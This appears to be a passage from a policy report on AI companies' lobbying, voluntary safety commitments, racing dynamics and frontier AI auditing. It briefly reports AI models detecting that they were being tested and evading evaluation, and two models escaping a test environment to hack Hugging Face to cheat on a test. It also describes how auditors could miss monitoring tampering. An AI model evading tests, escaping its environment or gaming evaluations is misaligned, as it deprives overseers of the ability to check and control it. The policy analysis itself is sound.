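Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which supports the deflection argument more than the entrenchment argument. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One thought developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not built a successful business from their products, a reason that no longer holds. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

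The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), examined news coverage of major AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate capture, some of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies use a method, but they miss private meetings and seldom show whether the pressure changed an official's decision.

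### Rivalry with China

Companies also argue that strict rules would help China. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies regularly made this argument to policymakers.

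Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that a country should give up safety rules because speed matters more to its security. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether deregulation would help them win. He argues that it would help only if a lead lasted, rules slowed companies down considerably, and the extra speed made the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

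Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A country that abolishes safety rules for such a lead may still face the risks long after the lead is gone. This argument is good as long as rivals catch up at a similar rate. It would be weaker if AI began to speed up its own development, since a lead of a few months could then mean a large difference in ability. Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed their lead is widening for this reason.

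Abiri's case against the second assumption relies largely on research into environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules usually had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. AI companies may be different, because a three-month delay does more harm in an industry where models quickly become outdated. His case against the third assumption, which doesn't depend on how fast companies can move, is that American models without safeguards could help foreign propagandists and hackers now, and people trying to make biological weapons later. He also argues that, in the longer term, a race could push countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

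Abiri thinks the idea survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. It does suit them, but they may also believe it. In September 2026 Trump urged companies to keep developing AI to keep the United States ahead of China, and said the industry already had enough regulation. Rivalry with China can also be a reason for more regulation. Pigman reports that Amodei has lobbied for a ban on selling Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. A critic therefore has to look at what a company asks for to find out whether it is using China as an excuse for light rules.

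### What each argument predicts

The entrenchment and deflection arguments predict different lobbying:

| | Entrenchment | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety laws | The company asks for them | The company opposes them or asks legislators to wait |
| Small developers | It wants the law to cover them | It has no special reason to care |
| Audits and licences | It supports expensive ones | It prefers its own framework, without outside checks |
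| Evidence against | It supports exempting small rivals | It supports duties that go beyond its current practice |

A company's support for a bill is also more informative if it comes early, while the company could still help defeat the bill. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill that is certain to pass, and it may endorse a weak bill to stop a stronger one.

If critics treat support for a law as proof that a company wants to exclude rivals, and opposition as proof that it wants to escape regulation, no lobbying record could count in the company's favour. Critics should therefore decide which argument they are making before they look at the record. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law is evidence against the simple forms of both arguments, because the law is binding and exempts small developers.

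The former congressional staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new expenses while its competitors have to catch up. This explanation fits the Illinois law better, because an audit against a company's own framework requires little change from a company that already follows it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare each duty in a bill with what the company was doing when it announced its support.

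### Sincerity and self-interest

Defenders reply that some AI companies have backed laws that would cost them money. Anthropic has given $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards, saying that vast sums had gone to the other side. The donation is strong evidence against deflection, since a company that wants to avoid binding rules has no reason to fund a campaign for them, but it is weak evidence against entrenchment, since a company would also pay for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Support for strict product liability would be more convincing, because the cost would fall mainly on the companies with the most widely used models.

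Early warnings are harder to reconcile with the entrenchment argument. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to protect from competitors at the time. Critics can answer that such warnings later helped OpenAI attract money and staff, and that Altman sounded more optimistic as the company grew. His early statements are good evidence of what he believed in 2015, but they don't show what guides OpenAI's lobbying now.

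Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all played down the danger of extinction from AI, although their companies had at least as much to gain from keeping newcomers out as OpenAI and Anthropic did. If talk of extinction were a reliable way to protect a dominant position, more of the dominant companies would use it.

A position can also be both sincere and self-interested. The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues gave several reasons why a company might support regulation, including real concern for public safety and a wish to embarrass a competitor. One said that some companies may honestly support a rule, but that others with more selfish aims can then use the honest companies' position. Self-interest can affect honest people's judgement. Executives who believe their own company is the most careful will naturally think that a rule which slows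 it down makes everyone less safe, and they may lobby against that rule as hard as someone who cares only about profit.

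## The view that commitments hold only when outsiders can check and punish

Delaying a product for safety tests loses a company the same sales whether or not its executives are sincere, so some observers give little weight to motives. They think a company keeps a promise that hurts its profits only if breaking it would hurt the company more, which depends on whether outsiders can discover a breach and punish it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but concludes that the industry should not police itself. Amodei has moved toward this view. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development, published in November 2026, warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

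### When keeping a promise pays

A company that thinks only of money keeps a promise if

C ≤ p × F + V

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, F is the penalty if they do, and V is the commercial value of trust that a company can't win by pretending, such as a contract with a hospital that insists on seeing the test results.

In an example with invented numbers, a company has promised to run a two-month safety test before every release, and each test costs it $40 million in lost sales. If outsiders caught it skipping a test, fines and cancelled contracts would cost it $200 million. Without an auditor, they would find out only if an employee talked. The chance of that is 5 percent, so the expected penalty is $10 million. The company would also lose $5 million in business from customers who demand proof. Skipping the test would therefore save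 it $40 million at an expected cost of $15 million.

If an auditor has a 32 percent chance of noticing a broken promise, the expected penalty rises to $64 million, and the company keeps its promise even if V stays the same. Without the auditor, the penalty would have to reach $700 million to have the same effect, and a company can't pay a fine larger than what it owns.

The 32 percent comes from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and spots a fault in an inspected one 80 percent of the time. Over three yearly audits, the chance of catching a given fault rises to 69 percent. A single audit might exceed that if the auditor could tell in advance which eight safeguards were most likely to be faulty.

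Companies do not always calculate this way. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls this the kind of expensive decision that AI companies almost never make.

### Why neither company wants to pause first

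Competition makes a promise harder to keep, because customers, investors and researchers may leave for a rival that does not wait. In the table, companies A and B must each decide whether to pause development. Each pair of invented numbers shows A's monthly profit, then B's, after allowing for the risk of a disaster.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

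If company B pauses, company A earns 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A earns 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. So A continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had paused. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed many companies wanted to take less risk than competition allowed.

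A company can protect itself by promising to pause only if its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei made limits on the speed of AI progress depend on coordination across the industry, though he committed Anthropic unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators. A condition can also loosen an existing promise. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

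Conditional promises work only if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose A will resume development as soon as it notices that B has resumed, and B looks a year ahead. B earns 36 over the year by keeping to the pause. If it cheats and A notices after one month, B earns 4 in that month and 1 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 15. B gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than eight months.

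*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. Two companies can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to keep both companies holding back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between countries, adds that computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could more quickly match the most advanced systems built before it.

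Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race if the risk of disaster is low, may either race or hold back if it is moderate, and hold back if it is high. Their result for high risk is more optimistic than the one from the simple table. Changing the table's numbers shows why. If the risk of disaster lowers the profit from continuing alone from 4 to 2, A will pause if it expects B to pause, but will continue if it expects B to continue. If the profit from continuing together also falls, from 1 to minus 1, A does better by pausing whatever B does. In the moderate case, an inspector could help without punishing anyone, by assuring each company that the other had paused. Penalties matter most when a disaster would hurt the public far more than it would hurt the companies, because then the companies may race even though society would want them to stop.

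In the model of competing AI laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a company that slows down alone still achieves something, because its rivals partly match the slowdown.

Companies could also appoint a shared auditor and promise to pause certain work if any company's model failed the auditor's tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that US competition law might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, although independent auditors and objective tests would help the companies defend it. A pause required by law would not raise this problem, and such a law could even benefit the companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model,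 suitable safety standards for both companies can benefit both, because each can rely on the other's efforts. But a weak standard for the second company alone can make the product less safe, because the developer leaves the safety work to its partner.

### A model of binding commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study companies that can sign safety agreements with each other. In this kind of model, players copy others who are doing well rather than working out the best strategy, so successful strategies spread.

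Companies meet in pairs and race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. In each round a company can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. If the two finish together, they share the prize. A company that skips precautions also risks a disaster in which it loses all its gains.

In the researchers' main example, careless companies are 50 percent faster. If the risk of disaster is below one third, two careless companies do better than two careful ones, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Above one third, both would do better by being careful. But a careless company wins the whole prize against a careful rival, so carelessness still spreads if the risk is below about 78 percent. When the risk is between one third and 78 percent, the companies therefore need some way to hold each other back.

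Before a race, each company decides whether to sign an agreement to take precautions, which applies only if both sign. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Careful if the rival signs, otherwise careless; punishes a signatory that cheats |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
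| Careful outsider | No | Always careful |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |

In the model, punishment slows down a company that breaks its commitment. A company that punishes a rival also loses some speed, but in a second version an outside institution does the punishing, and the companies give up nothing to have it done. Only companies that signed the commitment can be punished for carelessness.

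When companies could sign agreements, open risk-takers dominated if the risk was low, punishers if it was moderate and careful outsiders if it was high. Companies that refused to sign gained no advantage over punishers, because punishers were careless towards them. When the researchers instead allowed punishment of every careless company, including those that had promised nothing, effective penalties made companies careful even at low risks, where carelessness would have earned them more. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Some cheats survived when punishing others also harmed the company that did it.

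The result depends on assumptions that favour agreements. Companies in the model always see a breach and can slow down the company responsible, whereas real companies might have to sue it or damage its reputation. The model also has 100 companies that imitate each other, but only a few companies build frontier models. The researchers expect similar results when more than two companies race at once. More seriously, a disaster in the model harms only the careless company. A rule therefore counts as excessive if it reduces the companies' own gains, even though a real AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race.

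In this model, companies choose whether to sign, but those that sign and cheat face a penalty. The White House accord has no such penalty, so the model is better evidence for enforceable contracts than for pledges like the accord.

### Auditors inside the companies

In the model, companies can see each other's breaches, but real companies mostly can't. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new AI model looks from outside just like one answering users' questions. The article compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

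In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting independent auditors see what companies keep from the public. They want this to happen before a disaster, although strict oversight has often come afterwards. Drug companies did not need approval to sell a medicine until after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, and aviation standards rose sharply after an airliner crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. One exception is the US aviation law of 1926, which industry leaders pressed for because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

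The proposal, published in January, has four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper technical access, samples of training records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
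| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues guess that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began soon.

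The difference between the levels matters for the incentive argument because a brief audit that takes most of the company's statements on trust can catch a careless company but hardly raises the chance of catching a dishonest one. That chance, p, rises substantially only at the third level.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because they could learn little about a more powerful model that only employees use from testing a carefully protected public chatbot. At higher levels they would also track how the company uses its computing power, so that it could not easily hide a training run. To protect trade secrets, they could work on the company's premises or divide sensitive material among separate teams. The company should not see the test questions, since it could train its model to pass. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

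Under California's SB 813, an auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. That rule is not enough to make auditors independent, because an auditor may still soften a report to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, staff to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

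Amodei called the permanent outside evaluators in his plan the key step in making promises about the pace of development verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. They would be much harder to fool than visitors who stay for three weeks. But the company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

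Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. The people who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, partly because it detected that it was being tested about half the time. OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Captured auditors and box-ticking

Critics' best argument against relying on auditors comes from financial auditing. Auditors failed to stop enormous frauds at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues use the two cases to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would have even fewer potential clients. Companies could also choose a lenient auditor, as Ball feared they would with his certifiers. Or they could learn to satisfy a checklist without reducing the danger, especially if AI changes faster than the checklist.

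Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the United States created after the Enron scandal. An AI equivalent could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditing firms that did poor work. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries to reduce the risk of capture. Fixed standards would describe what an audit should achieve, while the methods could change with the technology.

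How auditors are paid also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators whom the government pays. Paying them only for catching unsafe companies works badly, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking, which leaves regulators little reason to develop better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government would then need its own way of discovering what they missed.

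These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors have struggled with conflicts of interest even after the post-Enron reforms. But an imperfect auditor can still change a company's decision. In the invented example above, the company keeps its promise once the chance of detection reaches 17.5 percent. The argument for auditing fails if capture lowers the chance below that level, or if customers and governments trust a certificate so much that they stop checking for themselves.

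### Four questions that divide the three views

Supporters of voluntary commitments, critics of safety messaging and people who stress outside enforcement disagree about four questions that evidence can help to answer:

| Question | Commitments prepare the way for law | Safety messaging delays or shapes law | Commitments need checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a company's public and lobbying positions match? | Largely; differences concern the details of a bill | No; it lobbies for weaker rules, or for rules that hurt rivals | They diverge when a rule would be expensive for the company |
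| Does it keep its promises? | Mostly, and it revises them openly | It keeps those that are vague or cheap | It keeps those that are cheap or that outsiders can check |
| Do outside checks change its conduct? | They help, along with pressure from staff and customers | Very little if the company chooses the checkers | Yes, if checkers can find concealment and someone can punish it |
| Do promises delay law or lead to it? | They lead to it by showing what works | They delay it, or lead to a law that suits the company | Either; what matters is whether the law adds inspections and penalties |

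Companies probably break more promises than the evidence shows. Researchers can count only the breaches they find, and companies have the strongest reason to keep the promises that outsiders can check. It is even harder to establish whether promises delay laws, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the promises.

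## What AI companies told the public and what they asked of lawmakers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. He later told it that requiring the government's prior approval would be disastrous.

### Altman's testimony on licensing

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would write. Altman first proposed a new federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he also proposed compulsory testing before release and called government intervention "critical" to reducing the risks of AI.

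Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, he said he didn't think so, though it could help.

Cruz had worded his question to get that answer, and much of Altman's reply concerned data, chips and infrastructure. When Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of it going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He still accepted regulation in general, but he had reversed himself on government permission. The difference between licensing a developer and approving a single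 model does not explain the change, because in 2023 Altman also wanted models to pass tests before release.

In June 2026 Altman still opposed prior approval. President Trump had just asked companies to submit new models for up to 30 days of voluntary government testing. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman urged Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for such tests, and to reject any requirement for government approval.

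OpenAI's position changed again on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports. He asked Congress for compulsory testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates" to the list. OpenAI would be accepting something close to what Altman had called disastrous 16 months earlier if an outside body could stop a release because a model had failed a test, but much less if the company could decide for itself whether the model had passed. *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (Diario TI,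 2026) notes that OpenAI did not name a federal bill, so there is no legal text to show which it meant.

OpenAI says it reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. In July, two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test. That was a good reason to reconsider, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and voters were growing more hostile to AI. The timing is therefore also consistent with the company acting only to protect its reputation.

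### The EU AI Act

While Altman was asking the Senate to require licences, OpenAI was lobbying for lighter rules in Brussels. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. During the negotiations, legislators considered treating general-purpose models as high-risk too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, collected companies' positions up to mid-2025 for an index of their safety practices and found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models.

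OpenAI argued that a model such as GPT-4 should face strict duties only if someone adapted it for a particular use. Google wanted the duties to fall on companies further down the supply chain, and Meta wanted an exemption for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The argument about use has some merit, because a company that turns a model into a tool for sorting job applications knows much more about the likely harm than the original developer. But that company usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

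According to the institute, OpenAI asked the EU for duties based on how AI is used, which could have left GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, outside the strict rules. OpenAI could have reconciled its two positions by asking for a threshold based on capability, as Altman did in Washington. The institute relies mostly on news reports about this lobbying, so the requests' exact wording may have been more nuanced.

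It found no public record that Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lobbied on the Act, and it did not assess Microsoft. OpenAI later announced, in 2025, that it would sign the code of practice for the most capable models, whereas Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess their dangers before release, submit to outside checks and report incidents. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI's letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the company supported federal regulation. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI also objected to the rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting, and warned that the bill might drive research abroad.

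Altman had proposed testing before release and independent audits a year earlier. After its letter, OpenAI did not press for comparable federal rules, and nine months later Altman told Cruz that he feared the government would set standards too early. This makes it less convincing for OpenAI to argue that he had asked for a federal agency, and that satisfying 50 states may mean spending a lot on paperwork without making anyone safer.

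Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill. After legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". This fits his public argument that the science of testing was too young for very prescriptive laws. Anthropic's public statements did not suggest that it wanted the stronger bill.

Google told legislators that safety rules such as compulsory evaluations before release would burden developers, and that California should wait for federal action. A few months earlier, it had published a framework in which it promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The two positions are compatible if Google objects only to a state enforcing such tests, but then its framework is poor evidence that it would welcome a law. Meta made similar objections to the bill, which were less surprising because its chief executive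 had publicly played down the danger of catastrophe.

Musk supported SB 1047 in a post on X, saying he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. The post is evidence of his view, and probably of xAI's, since he runs the company. But if a political donation by OpenAI's president doesn't represent OpenAI, Musk's post isn't quite an official xAI position either.

Business associations also opposed the bill. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber told Newsom that the bill's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. He vetoed the bill the following month.

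### Pre-emption and the 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress put a moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill, without adding any federal safety rules in their place. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, according to two people familiar with the matter (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Amodei made the same case publicly in the New York Times. The lobbying was risky for Anthropic because it angered White House officials, who had power over export rules and government contracts. That makes this one of the clearest cases in which a company's public and private positions matched.

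OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked the Trump administration earlier that year for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Each wanted a single national framework and said that differing state laws would slow innovation. These requests are weaker evidence that the companies supported the moratorium than critics sometimes assume, because a company can want a federal law to replace state laws and still object to Congress abolishing them without a replacement. But there is little sign that the three companies made their support for pre-emption conditional on strict federal rules.

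Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified beside Altman in May 2025. He agreed that "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels" would slow innovation. Unlike Altman, he said the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards.

The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill, but its supporters tried again. Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* describes an attempt late in 2025 to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, along with a draft executive order to undermine state laws. He says this happened at the request of "a handful of Silicon Valley executives", but that does not show what any particular company wanted.

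### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Reporters disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53, the 2025 Californian law on safety frameworks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that it lobbied against the bill but also describes its later public support for the law. OpenAI's letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025 explains some of the confusion. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto. He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had done either of two things:

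- signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's code of practice
- made a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code. It had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluate its models for national security risks. So under its own proposal, OpenAI would have complied with the Californian law from the first day. This would matter less if signing the EU code were the only way to comply, because according to Lehane the code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering. But a developer could have complied through a federal agreement instead, and an agreement about national security tests need not require it to publish a safety framework or report accidents to the state.

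The letter therefore falls between support and opposition. OpenAI accepted that California would have a law but asked for a version that would have added almost nothing to its existing obligations. It may have opposed the bill more directly in meetings, but the letter is not evidence either way. In a public post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) described the choice as between clear national standards and a patchwork of state rules that could slow innovation "without improving safety". That description did not indicate how lenient its proposed alternative was.

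Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had approved it.

A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. It proposed stronger cybersecurity rules and a requirement that developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins to other computer systems. OpenAI was already introducing such safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and said they had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Lehane's 2025 letter had asked California to exempt small developers because large companies could more easily afford to comply.

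Most of the evidence about what companies wanted from New York's RAISE Act comes from trade associations. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which Meta belongs, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. The Future of Life Institute links Google to both groups. The AI Alliance, which also has ties to Meta, wrote to state leaders against the bill's scope. Large members probably have some say in such letters, but associations also act for members that disagree with each other, so the letters don't show whether Google or Meta would have said the same in its own name. Anthropic was not wholly in favour either, as its co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the bill in 2025.

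### State laws in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 throughout its passage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The main objection to the bill's annual audits came from TechNet, an association of technology executives, whose representative said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Two of the leading developers accepted the audits anyway, which shows that an association's position can be a poor guide to what individual companies will accept.

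Legislators amended the bill, in part to address concerns raised by Anthropic and others, including an AI safety group. Those amendments clarified who may conduct audits, what audits must cover and how auditors should protect trade secrets. Legislators also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue. The state attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company required to hire an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than that company, so although the law they supported imposes real duties, its fines are small relative to their revenue.

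The law still matters nationally. Illinois, California and New York together account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to legislators cited in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer that has to meet these states' requirements may find it easier to do so everywhere, which is also why industry groups want Congress to override them.

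OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in its September 2026 statement. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had previously lobbied against some of them. Newsom signed two of the bills the same day, so the endorsement came too late to affect them much. One was SB 813, which lets developers choose whether to hire a verifier, and the other set up a register of AI auditors. A third bill, which would have cost OpenAI little, required companies that make or supply synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences.

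The fourth bill, SB 1119, is better evidence of a change because it required risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots used by children. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), sent to Newsom on 28 August, strongly supported the bill and said it built on protections the company had long offered in its own products. The extra cost of complying may therefore have been modest.

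### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In autumn 2026 Anthropic itself proposed overriding some state laws, in a draft federal safety bill that it had circulated among members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would regularly review each company.

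Under a draft bill pitched by Anthropic, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those rules are central to the AI laws in California and Illinois.

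Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill contradicts that statement only if it is not a strong law. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it was not. He found that it had stronger pre-emption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, the bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He concluded that Anthropic was protecting its business interests at the expense of safety.

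Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than what other leading developers had offered. But he agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. It gave regulators almost no power to write further rules, and it limited their power to shut down a model in an emergency. It was stronger on auditors' access to information and had auditors work continuously.

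Bullock also suggested a respectable reason for the weaker powers: a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic had grounds to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Protection from arbitrary orders would be good for Anthropic and could also be good law. The lack of a power to write rules is harder to defend, because states would lose the ability to update their audit and disclosure requirements while the federal government would gain little ability to update its own.

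Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Anthropic had wanted since 2024 to let Congress override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He described the draft as an early attempt to write up Anthropic's ideas for a few offices, and said it left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on pre-emption so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. He also defended including pre-emption on tactical grounds, saying that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law without limits on regulation.

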